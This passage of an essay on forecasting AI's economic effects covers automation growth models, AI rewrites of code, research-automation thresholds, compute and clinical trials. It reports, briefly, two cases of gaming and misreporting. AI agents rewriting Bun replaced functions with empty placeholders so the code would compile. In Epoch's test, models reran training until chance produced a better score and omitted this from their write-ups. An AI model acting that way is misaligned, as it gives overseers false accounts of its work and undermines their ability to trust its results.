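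The share of growth attributed to automation also depends on the definition. It is zero if only the switch itself counts, and 87% in the calculation that stops automation in 1950. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February 2026, puts it at around half. Jones and Tonetti's qualitative point is more secure than any of these numbers. When tasks are weak links, improving the machines that do old tasks has diminishing returns, and growth depends on machines taking over new tasks.

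### From ideas to machines and back

In the forward-looking model, automation and research reinforce each other. Society spends a fixed share of output on research, which adds to a stock of ideas. In the version that continues past patterns, 1% more ideas makes machines 4.1% better and people 0.5% better. As machines improve faster than people, they become the cheaper choice for the next-hardest task. This raises output and therefore research spending, which produces more ideas. Ideas also become harder to find, so research spending has to grow by 3% a year to keep the stock of ideas growing by 1% a year.

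To see how strong the loop is, suppose that output rises by an extra 1%. Research spending rises by 1% too, and in the long run this adds a third of a percent to the stock of ideas. Through better machines, newly automated tasks and further investment, those ideas eventually raise output by about 0.95%. Jones and Tonetti call this number Φ (phi). Each trip round the loop returns 95% of the one before, so a single push dies away. But the population grows by 1% a year, which pushes the loop continually, and growth in income per person approaches

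0.95% + 0.95² % + 0.95³ % + … = 19% a year

though extremely slowly. If Φ is above 1, each trip is larger than the last. Growth then speeds up until the equations give infinite income at a definite date, which economists call explosive growth. Real economies would run short of land or energy first, so the date is best read as the time when the model stops working.

A rough formula links Φ to the automation rate, the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year:

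Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3%

Φ is just below 1 at the estimated 1.7% a year and reaches 1 at 1.75%, so an error of 0.05 percentage points in ChatGPT's figures is enough to change the model's distant future from very fast growth to an explosion. Φ was above 1 in the January draft and 0.95 in the March draft. Whether Φ is slightly above or below 1 matters much less for the next few decades, because the two feedback loops take a very long time to diverge.

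### Two simulations, and how they have changed

The March draft runs two simulations from 2020. In the first, which continues past patterns, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with steady growth. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, where their productivity grew 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people's. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some necessary tasks always need people.

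Weak links slow even this explosion. In a simplified version of the loop without them, the explosion comes after

1 / ((Φ − 1) × starting growth rate)

years. With a Φ of 2.06 and starting growth of 4.2%, that is between 22 and 23 years, whereas the full simulation takes about 40.

The dates in the fast simulation are already wrong. It shows incomes growing by about 5% a year in 2026, while Furman put recent growth in US output per hour at 1.5%. Someone who believes that AI will spread the computer industry's pace to everything else should start the simulation later than 2020, perhaps several years from now.

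The numbers have also changed with each version of the work. Jones presented newer ones at Stanford in May 2026.

| Version | Past patterns: incomes above trend in 2040 | Past patterns: incomes above trend in 2060 | Computer-like pace: growth in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, January | 4% | 19% | – |
| Jones and Tonetti, March | 3% | 13% | 9.6% |
| Jones, May | 4% | 15% | 13.0% |

Commentators have quoted all three. In July 2026, Peter McCluskey's blog, Bayesian Investor, used the 13% growth rate with a σ of 0.2, while the March draft uses 0.3. Anyone comparing such figures should check that they come from the same version. The revisions are small compared with the gap between the two simulations. In the March draft, one puts incomes in 2040 at 3% above trend and the other at 140% above.

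Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect something in between. Past growth fits the slower one better. Conversable Economist quotes Jones's observation that America's long-run growth rate stayed at about 2% through the arrival of electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Perhaps a steady supply of such inventions kept growth from falling, and AI will do the same for a few more decades.

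Growth in output is also a poor guide to how soon AI could do damage. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks forward. An economy gains a lot only after machines have strengthened nearly every link, but someone using AI to hack the financial system needs to break only one.

### Why three different endings look alike for decades

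Jones and Tonetti ran each simulation with three assumptions about the hardest tasks. In the first, machines eventually take over all of them, growth explodes and all income goes to the owners of capital. In the second, people keep a share of tasks that shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and capital's share of income stays at a little over a third. In the third, people permanently keep about 3% of tasks, all of them necessary. Growth then eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve, and nearly all income goes to workers because their labour is the only scarce thing left.

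Yet in the simulation based on past patterns, the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, because the last 3% of tasks cannot make a difference until machines reach them. Until then, output depends on the tasks that machines are currently taking over, which are the same in all three cases. By ChatGPT's estimate, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. If machines took over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, people's share would take about 110 years to fall to 3%. Automation speeds up in the simulation, so the paths diverge somewhat sooner.

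This limits what anyone can learn from economic statistics. If the past-patterns simulation is right about the pace, a forecaster who gives full automation a 10% chance and one who gives it 90% could both study growth figures until the 2090s and have no reason to change their minds. They would learn more by studying the hardest tasks directly, for example by testing whether robots can look after patients or rewire houses.

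Growth figures are more useful than estimates of the share of tasks people do for telling the slow simulation from the fast one. Growth in 2030 is above 6% in one and barely above 2% in the other. The share of tasks people do starts at 19% and falls in ten years to about 16% at the slow pace and about 13% at the fast one. Errors like those in the ChatGPT estimates could easily hide that difference.

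The disagreement about the last few tasks matters little for a forecast that ends in 2050 if automation stays near its past pace, but it does matter if the pace is closer to that of the computer industry, because that simulation reaches its explosion in the decade after 2050.

### Invention that goes where it is needed

In his reply to the January draft, Coey calls the accounting of past growth reasonable, but notes that a growth economist would have recognized its building blocks ten years ago and that nothing in it is specific to AI.

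In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task. But real inventors choose what to work on, and Coey expects strong incentives to pull them towards the bottlenecks. Weak links would increase those incentives. For example, if software became nearly free while electricians' pay kept rising, a company that could build a wiring robot would easily find customers.

The historical estimates already include some of this effect, however. Firms have always had reason to replace expensive labour, and Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks they automated used at least as much labour as the average task. Directed invention speeds up their forecast only if AI makes inventors better at targeting such tasks than they have been since 1950. Driving shows that a large incentive may not be enough to automate a task quickly. Jones points out that driverless cars finished a desert race organised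 by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in 2005, more than 20 years ago. Several rich companies have worked on driverless cars since.

Coey also doubts that the difficulty of finding new ideas will stay the same, since AI can help scientists search and combine earlier work. In the model, research spending now has to grow by 3% to increase ideas by 1%. If AI lowered that to 2%, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4 and growth would eventually explode. But if growth starts at 2% a year, the explosion is more than a century away under the simplified formula. Easier research would matter much by 2050 only if automation also spread faster.

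Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third input that grows with spending on AI. Machines in the model can already replace a person at a task completely, so digital workers would differ mainly in handling many tasks at once and being cheap to copy. They could take over the cognitive tasks much faster than 1.7% a year. They would do less to automate tasks that need a physical presence, such as caring for a confused patient at night. Coey admits that such extensions are far easier to propose than to build.

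### Whether robots arrive around 2030

McCluskey expects robots that can do general physical labour as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He reads the slow simulation as implying that such robots will not exist until the 2040s or later, and he thinks this difference in timing explains nearly all of his disagreement with Jones.

He distrusts the historical trend because earlier machines each did one thing. A combine harvester is no use in a car plant, so engineers had to automate one task at a time and left the hardest for last. He argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when it began to apply what it learned on one task to others. The industry data behind the accounting end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of an effect. He also cites a graph from METR, a research group that tests AI systems, in which the length of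 the tasks AI can complete keeps increasing. He claims the pattern will hold for physical tasks too, and that the remaining problems with robots are mostly ordinary hardware engineering.

The argument about general learning is a good one, and extrapolating from 1950 cannot refute it. The inference from computer tasks to physical ones is weaker. METR's graph covers work that a model can practise on a computer, whereas a robot has much less experience from which to learn about loose wires and frightened patients. Driverless cars are mixed evidence, since the executives were too optimistic about them and Brooks was too pessimistic.

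Even if capable robots arrived in 2030, they would not automate physical work that year. Manufacturers would have to build enormous numbers of them, and hospitals and building firms would have to reorganise around them, as factories did around the electric motor. McCluskey believes that his assumptions would produce his growth rates if put into Jones and Tonetti's model. The model would also have to include the adoption lag, which makes 30% growth by 2040 look unlikely even if he is right about when the robots arrive.

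### Work that growth does not need

McCluskey adds that machines may never take over dementia care or professional sport, but that growth requires neither. This conflicts with Jones and Tonetti's formula, in which every task is a weak link. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo precisely distinguishes work that growth requires from work that it does not. He models a world with artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power, a higher threshold than transformative AI.

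Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only if the amount of the task, or its marginal value, also grows without limit. Other tasks are supplementary. As computing power expands, the economy automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Fortune (2026) reports Restrepo's suggestion that a large share of today's jobs may not be needed for growth and may never be automated.

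If people keep some jobs for ever, the effect on growth and wages depends on whether those jobs are necessary or supplementary. In Jones and Tonetti's model they are necessary, so growth becomes very slow and workers earn nearly all income. In Restrepo's model they are supplementary, so output keeps growing in line with computing power. Wages approach the cost of the computing that could do the same work, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

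Which description fits a given job is partly an empirical question. If people spend a growing share of their incomes on child care as other things get cheaper, child care is acting as a weak link. If they cut back on it and buy more of something else, it isn't holding the economy back. The Baumol effect, in which spending shifts towards industries with slow productivity growth, suggests that at least some personal services are weak links.

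Restrepo's results describe where the economy ends up but not when it gets there. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives a reason the transition could be slow. Moravec's paradox is that many things people do easily, such as walking or handling objects, are hard for machines. Bara assumes that physical tasks require much more computation than cognitive ones, and shows that if some physical bottlenecks are impossible to automate, workers keep a positive share of income indefinitely.

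He illustrates this with an economy of two equally important tasks, one cognitive and one physical. Replacing an hour of human work takes ten million times as much computing for the physical task, and the total supply of computing grows by about 22% a year. The cognitive task is automated after 11.5 years and the physical one after 92. If computing doubled every year, they would be automated after a little over 3 years and about 27. His figures for the computing required are rough, and the example assumes that robots need only computing, but it shows that a large difference in difficulty can mean a delay of only a couple of decades when computing grows fast enough.

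### Bottlenecks that data or other research can loosen

Robots and AI systems also need data. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models data as a by-product of work. Each time people or machines perform a task, they generate data that machines can use to learn it. A machine's productivity at a task rises with the data on that task, with diminishing returns. For example, if productivity rises with the square root of the data, four times the data makes the machine twice as productive.

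With σ below 1, machines in this model end up doing almost everything. If automation stopped permanently at some task, people would keep doing the remaining work, because the economy needs it, and data on that work would keep accumulating. Meanwhile, the output of the automated tasks would become so plentiful that capital would become cheap relative to labour. Eventually a machine would be the cheaper choice for the next task too. Farboodi and colleagues describe workers as training their own replacements, and find that wages stagnate in the long run.

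If the economy's stock of machines stays fixed, the last tasks are automated slowly because the human share of tasks falls as a power of time. In Jones and Tonetti's accounting, a constant automation rate halves the human share in equal intervals, while under a power law each halving can take longer than the one before. If the share were proportional to 1/t and took ten years to fall from 20% to 10%, it would take another twenty to reach 5% and forty more to reach 2.5%. Once investment in machines responds to the gains, this slowdown no longer prevents growth from exploding in the model, however quickly the returns to data diminish.

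Data from one task can also help automate another. If a chain of such links connects every task to every other, the economy becomes fully automated in the long run whatever the value of σ. In the meantime, a tightly linked core of tasks may be automated much sooner than the rest, because data takes longer to reach the others. One would expect roughly this pattern with programming and plumbing, with programming automated first. The strength of these links is an open question. Farboodi and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who sees signs that models that improve at coding also improve at general reasoning but would like much more evidence.

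The model's weakest assumption is that work automatically produces usable data. This holds for driverless cars, which record every trip. For many other jobs it doesn't: AI companies currently pay lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce training examples, and nobody records most of what a good nurse does. Farboodi and colleagues expect this problem to go away as AI learns from video. They also find that firms invest too little in automating data-poor tasks, because each firm ignores the value of its data to everyone else. A government that wanted faster growth could therefore subsidise machines for the scarce tasks even before they are profitable.

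Research fields can help one another in a similar way. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, replace the single stock of ideas with a network of sectors, in which discoveries in one raise the productivity of research in others. Suppose, for example, that 1% more progress in either chips or software leads to another 0.6% in the same field and 0.5% in the other. Progress in one field alone would fade, since each round would be only 0.6 times the last. If both advance by 1%, each gets 0.6% from itself and 0.5% from the other, so every round is 1.1 times the last and growth speeds up.

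Automating research tasks strengthens both effects, according to Davidson and colleagues, because it offsets diminishing returns within a field and increases the spillovers between fields. The scarce tasks benefit only if those spillovers reach them. Better chips and software make a robot's control system cheaper to train, for example, but they do not by themselves produce its motors, joints and batteries. A field that receives few spillovers can still hold the others back.

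## Whether AI can supply its own complements

The electric motor needed new machine tools, power stations and factory layouts, and people had to design all of them. AI can do some of this kind of work itself. If it can write the software, plan the reorganisation and do the research that its users are waiting for, forecasts based on the delays that followed earlier technologies will overestimate how long AI needs. Some complements will be easier for AI to supply than others, because writing a program takes almost nothing but thinking and typing, while building a power line also requires copper, a crew and a permit.

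### Rewriting a large program

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, an engineer at Anthropic, used Claude to translate a program called Bun from the programming language Zig to another, Rust, in 11 days. Bun runs and packages JavaScript code, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the program had 535,496 lines of Zig. Programmers have to release memory by hand in Zig, and small mistakes kept causing crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate it, during which they could not have fixed or added anything else. Without AI, he would have kept the Zig version.

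He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to convert each common pattern, and Claude wrote up the conclusions as a guide. After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated each file, and two others checked the changes for mistakes without seeing the translator's reasoning. The first full translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors. The copies fixed those, then kept working until all of Bun's tests passed. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or 31 cents a line.

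The copies also made mistakes that a person had to notice. Some ran commands that interfered with one another's files, and others got functions to compile by replacing them with empty placeholders. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading their output and changing their instructions when he found a problem.

The project depended on a complement that already existed, Bun's test suite. The tests make more than a million checks, and they could be used on the Rust version because Bun's developers had written them in a language other than Zig. They still missed some faults, and Sumner lists 19 that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an article for software engineers, that repeating the feat requires a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough set of tests, and a willingness to spend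 a lot on AI without knowing how well it will work.

Sumner also deliberately kept Bun's design the same. In June, Anthropic moved its coding product, Claude Code, to the new version. It started 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise "barely anyone noticed". That is an engineering success, but the rewrite replaced a tool without changing how anybody works.

### Old systems in ordinary firms

Many banks, airlines and governments run on programs in COBOL, a language from 1959. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s COBOL Bet Shakes Mainframe Economics*, moving off COBOL means working out decades of undocumented business rules and rebuilding data structures designed for mainframe computers, in industries where regulators control the pace of change. Most of the developers who built these systems have retired. An ordinary firm therefore often lacks both of Sumner's main advantages, tests that define what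 the code should do and an expert who knows it. If an old program has calculated some pensions slightly wrongly for thirty years, someone has to decide whether the new one should copy the error.

AI speeds up the translation even for systems much larger than Bun. The trade publication CIO Dive reports that the bank Morgan Stanley has converted more than 17 million lines of old code with a tool it built itself, saving over a million hours of manual coding. Toyota's North American business used an Amazon tool to convert more than 40 million lines of COBOL. Lines converted and hours saved are weak evidence of what the firms gained once the new code was running.

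The consulting firm Gartner predicted in June that more than 70% of mainframe migrations started in 2026 would fail because managers had overestimated what generative AI could do, though nobody can check this yet. Matt Brasier, a Gartner analyst, told CIO Dive that the unsolved problem is commercial. Firms have to decide whether a new system is worth the cost of changing procedures and retraining staff. North Carolina's motor vehicle agency is paying $84.8 million to replace five COBOL systems, train staff and move the data.

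Suppose translating the code makes up a third of the cost of such a project. If AI made translation free, the cost would fall by a third, and a firm that expected benefits worth only half the original cost would still keep its old system.

AI also makes the old system cheaper to keep, because it can explain undocumented code and write tests for it. The owner of the old factory faced the same kind of choice, between making an article there for $90 and making it in a new electric plant for $100. If AI cut those costs to $80 and $85, the owner would still keep using the old factory. Keeping the old system might delay AI's effects less than it seems to. If AI tools can work directly with data on the mainframe, as IBM and other suppliers hope, replacing the mainframe is a helpful complement but not a necessary one.

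### Redesigning the work

AI might help firms reorganise by telling them what others have tried. Such information helped the start-ups in Kim, Kim and Koning's experiment, and a good model could give any firm that asked a version tailored to its records. No study yet shows that this works in large, old firms.

Models also cannot yet reliably take over whole jobs, even at organisations that know the models well. The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The two models named in the title were the strongest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Managers who redesign a department around AI therefore still have to decide who checks which parts of the work.

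Even a perfect plan for reorganizing work needs people to accept it. Some staff lose responsibilities, others have to learn new ones, and a firm discovers some of its mistakes only by running the new procedure for a while. AI could shorten the planning and perhaps the learning, but the staff still have to agree. New firms can avoid much of this, so AI may spread partly through new firms taking customers from old ones, much as electric drive spread through new factories. This also takes time, and new organizations have less scope to replace existing ones in health care, education and government.

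### When AI improves AI research

AI companies use their models to look for better ways of building models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this would make AI progress speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. Fully automating research would not be enough by itself, because ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

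In their basic model, algorithms are 1% more efficient when developers can train an equally capable model with about 1% less computing. Better algorithms affect the next year's improvement in two ways:

- Let a be the percentage change in the yearly improvement when existing algorithms are 1% better and everything else is the same. Earlier discoveries can help researchers, but they also use up the easy ideas.
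- Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research. If 1% better algorithms raise capability by b%, and 1% more capability raises the yearly improvement by c%, the strength of this feedback is b × c.

Progress accelerates by itself when

a + b × c > 1

The threshold is 1 because a growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by the level already reached. If algorithms become 1% better and the yearly improvement rises by only 0.8%, the growth rate falls. Suppose a is 0.4. If b × c is also 0.4, the sum is 0.8, and the growth rate falls to 63% of its initial value by the time algorithms are ten times as efficient. If b × c is 0.8, the sum is 1.2, and the growth rate rises to 158% of its initial value over the same tenfold gain. The condition is equivalent to the one on Φ in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, but it covers only AI research.

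Nobody has measured a or c directly, so Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three quantities that are easier to estimate:

return on research × extra research per point of capability × points of capability from better algorithms > 1

The first is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is 1. For the third they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points. The second quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

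One estimate of how close AI companies are to the threshold compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity at the start of that period, but in 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Meeting it would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

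The 9% is probably too high for its period, since engineers tend to overestimate their gains and their labour is only one input to research. But it is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising. The threshold is just as uncertain. They cite another estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, that algorithmic efficiency across the whole process of building a model improves tenfold a year. Using that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% estimate exceeds. If research inputs are instead growing fivefold a year, the threshold rises to 23%. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing it spends on running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months, so inputs may well be growing faster than they used to. The calculation is more useful for showing what to measure than for settling whether the threshold has been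 passed.

### Acceleration that does not reach the economy

AI could speed up its own development without speeding up much else. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Their condition for acceleration includes only the narrow ones. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, better algorithms must keep improving them at a similar rate, and a shortage of data about ordinary work might prevent that.

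They think a narrow acceleration is the more likely of the two in the near term, and that it would be concentrated in work whose results are easy to check, such as software, games and mathematics. AI could then solve long-standing mathematical problems while progress in messier fields stayed slow, which resembles the situation at the end of 2026. A narrow acceleration could still spread to other fields, for example if it produced an AI that learned a new job from a few examples.

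The acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half the computing, and that AI is good at improving only one. If AI cuts the computing needed for that process by a factor of 100, the total falls to 50.5% of its original level. Overall efficiency then almost doubles, but further progress on the same process adds almost nothing.

In 2025 the economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) made a similar argument about research in general. As Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) summarise it in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, the steps of research that are hard to improve become bottlenecks. If a project takes ten months, six for reading, programming and analysis and four for running experiments, an AI that did the first part instantly would make the project 2.5 times faster. Further improvement at those tasks would not speed it up any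 more.

Bazzichi and colleagues ask which ideas firms would pursue with AI's help. In their model, combining ideas from distant fields is less likely to work but brings larger rewards. AI makes distant combinations easier, so firms at first become more ambitious. But it also helps their rivals, who then overtake each invention sooner. Beyond some level of automation, firms may therefore go back to small, quick improvements.

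Evidence on how AI affects the direction of research is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study in which natural scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. These scientists may already have been unusually productive. Another study found that research on proteins whose structures had been unknown increased after the release of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The direction matters because the complements that AI lacks, such as good methods for handling delicate objects, tend to be in areas with little data, and AI helps researchers most where data is plentiful.

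### How good AI already is at research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether models choose experiments well. The researchers wrote eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting the best data for training a small model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI always wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one advanced chip. They also gave the problems to 24 human experts under the same conditions and compared each model with the best human attempt.

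The experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, to reach the same quality of result, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. The model's runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. The best models' efficiency by this measure had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how quickly they reached them, doubled every 14.6 months, and that rate did not increase.

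Jaffe and Sherburn also checked the proposals for originality and found that most of the better ones combined published methods. None of the 540 they classified contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts did not invent anything either, which weakens this as evidence against the models. Forty hours of computing on a problem with a clear score may not require invention. The clear score may also have helped the models. Their efficiency fell by roughly half when the researchers withheld it on four of the problems, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

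In a second test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time to devise a new training method. It compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for making training slower, and Fable 5 achieved nothing useful. Newer models, which had probably read the paper on the human method, did better but still did not fully match it. So even models that probably knew the idea had trouble carrying it out.

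Both models also misreported their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out. People therefore had to check everything, which is a slow step in research. However, the 15% compares the models with one successful paper. Most human researchers who spent the same resources looking for a new method would also fail, so the figure is less useful for comparing AI with the typical researcher.

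Two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, support the same conclusion as Epoch's test. According to the post, most benchmarks cover narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. Epoch AI has also divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far AI automates each, which should help show which steps stay slow. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that AI's research abilities are also becoming harder to measure, so test results from even a few months ago could be out of date.

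Cunningham and colleagues' 9% leaves out skill at choosing experiments, and Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the effect of adding it. If their trend also holds inside AI companies, each extra point of capability makes experimental computing about 15% more effective. Acceleration would then be self-sustaining over most of the plausible range for the remaining unknown, which is how much a more capable model increases the research done by each chip running AI researchers. But this assumes that AI directs every experiment and that no money goes to human researchers. If a third of the budget still pays people, acceleration is self-sustaining only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

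Real companies have been well outside those limits. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, and that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments. A company with that budget would fail the test even with the trend in Jaffe and Sherburn's results. Companies are changing their budgets quickly, so the share of research spending that still goes to people is one of the most useful numbers they could publish.

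### Chips, power, data centres and robots

Better algorithms can replace some physical capital. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to the level of the 2019 language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Training a model to that level now takes far fewer chips and much less electricity.

At the frontier, though, algorithms and chips seem to be complements. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme version, capability equals computing multiplied by either algorithmic quality or computing, whichever is smaller. A company with 10 units of computing and algorithms of quality 10 has a capability of 100. Raising the algorithms' quality to 1,000 adds nothing until the company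 buys more chips. Real algorithms surely depend less on scale than this, and researchers may have found large-scale methods mainly because they expected to have large computers. But if the extreme version is even partly right, research by AI would slow down when growth in the supply of chips did.

That supply is still growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at that pace, growth in total capacity will slow towards 2.5-fold a year.

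Money may limit the growth of computing before engineering does. By Furman's figures, Americans spend about 2.5% of GDP a year on data centres and their equipment. If that spending tripled every year, it would reach two-thirds of GDP in three years, which is impossible. Computing can grow faster than spending because each generation of chips does more work per dollar, and AI that designed better chips could help with that. AI companies' revenue, which has grown about threefold a year, can also pay for more chips. This creates a feedback loop through the whole economy, but investors still supply most of the money, so the loop depends partly on their willingness to keep investing.

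Building also requires consent. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had abandoned projects worth $85 billion in three years. The $85 billion is about a tenth of one year's spending at the present rate, so the opposition has slowed the boom only slightly. It could matter much more if it spread, because new power stations and transmission lines also need sites and permits. AI might help developers find better sites or design buildings that use less water and power, but it cannot make local residents want them.

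Robots combine several of these problems. AI can train control software in simulated rooms, which reduces the need for physical practice, but manufacturers still have to make millions of robots in factories that other people have to build and equip. Once robots can do much of that work, they could help make more robots, and their number might then grow very quickly. The early stage is difficult because people must still do most of the building, and customers have to find out how often the robots break or hurt someone.

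### Drug trials and rules

Even after AI has helped find a drug, testing and approval can take years. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find drugs, announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (September 2026) that by 9 September it had treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs. Phase 3 trials are the large final tests that regulators usually require before approval. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug found with generative AI. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

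A more intelligent AI would not make patients' lungs change faster, so the trial would still have to run until the people who take the drug differ clearly from those who do not. AI might shorten the trial a little by finding suitable patients sooner or by detecting an early sign that reliably predicts the final result. Regulators would have to accept that sign before the trial could rely on it, and checking it requires other trials that ran to the end.

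AI could help more by choosing better drugs to test. Suppose each trial takes four years and a company tests one drug at a time. If one drug in four works, finding a success takes four trials on average, or 16 years. If AI raised the chance to one in two, the average would fall to eight years, even with trials as long as before. Companies that can afford to test several drugs at once would gain less, because they already avoid much of the waiting. In both cases, the wait can't fall below the length of a single trial unless the rules change.

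Rules can also interrupt the supply of AI. Gergely reports that US export controls made Claude Fable, the family of models that Sumner used, unavailable for a time in mid-2026. Better models might make such interventions more frequent, since governments worry most about the strongest ones. Some rules exist only because nobody could easily check an AI's work, and better checking tools could make regulators willing to relax them. Other rules determine who is to blame when something goes wrong, or who bears the burden of a change. These rules involve choices between people's interests, and more intelligence might clarify the options without making agreement more likely.

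### Which waits more intelligence can shorten

The table sorts the complements above by how much of their delay comes from thinking, assuming AI somewhat better than the models of late 2026.

| Complement | Does more intelligence shorten the wait? | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Software with thorough tests | Yes, by a great deal | Supervision by someone who knows the code |
| Replacing old business systems | Partly | Unwritten rules, moving data, retraining |
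| New procedures inside firms | Uncertain | Agreement, practice, correcting mistakes |
| Tuning and combining known AI methods | Yes, by a great deal | Running the experiments |
| New ideas in AI research | Uncertain | Invention, checking, computing |
| Chips, power and data centres | Partly | Construction, money, permits |
| Capable robots in large numbers | Uncertain | Physical testing, factories, safety |
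| Clinical trials | Only a little | Patients' bodies, regulators' decisions |

The first and last rows are fairly secure. The uncertain rows matter more to a forecast, and evidence on them should arrive at different times. If models invented new training methods without help, that would settle much of the question about research, and researchers could detect it within months by repeating Epoch's test on papers the newest models have not seen. Firms' procedures will take longer to judge because researchers have to follow the same firms for several years. For robots, production numbers and the hours each one works without help will be more informative than demonstrations.

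If AI shortened several of these waits, more of the complements would arrive together, but a single slow one could still cancel much of the gain. For example, if software, research and reorganisation each took one year instead of ten, but a clinical trial still took four years, a new treatment that needed all of them could arrive in four years instead of ten if the work ran in parallel. If the trial could begin only after the research had finished, the treatment would arrive in five years instead of fourteen.

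## Building a forecast that includes complements

Forecasters can estimate when a drug trial or a power line will be finished. To forecast AI's effect on health or the economy, they have to combine many such estimates with a forecast of AI's abilities, then estimate what people gain while some complements are still missing. A survey of economists suggests that AI's abilities are the smaller source of uncertainty.

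### Forecasting ability and effect separately

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked four groups to predict US economic growth. The groups were 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy, 38 forecasters with excellent track records, and 401 members of the public. Everyone gave an overall forecast and a separate one for each of three levels of AI ability in 2030:

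- If progress is slow, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- If it is moderate, AI can do almost all of those that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere that people can drive.
- If it is rapid, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The researchers also told respondents that the levels described what AI could do, and that regulation or the difficulty of fitting it into firms might delay its use. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual growth.

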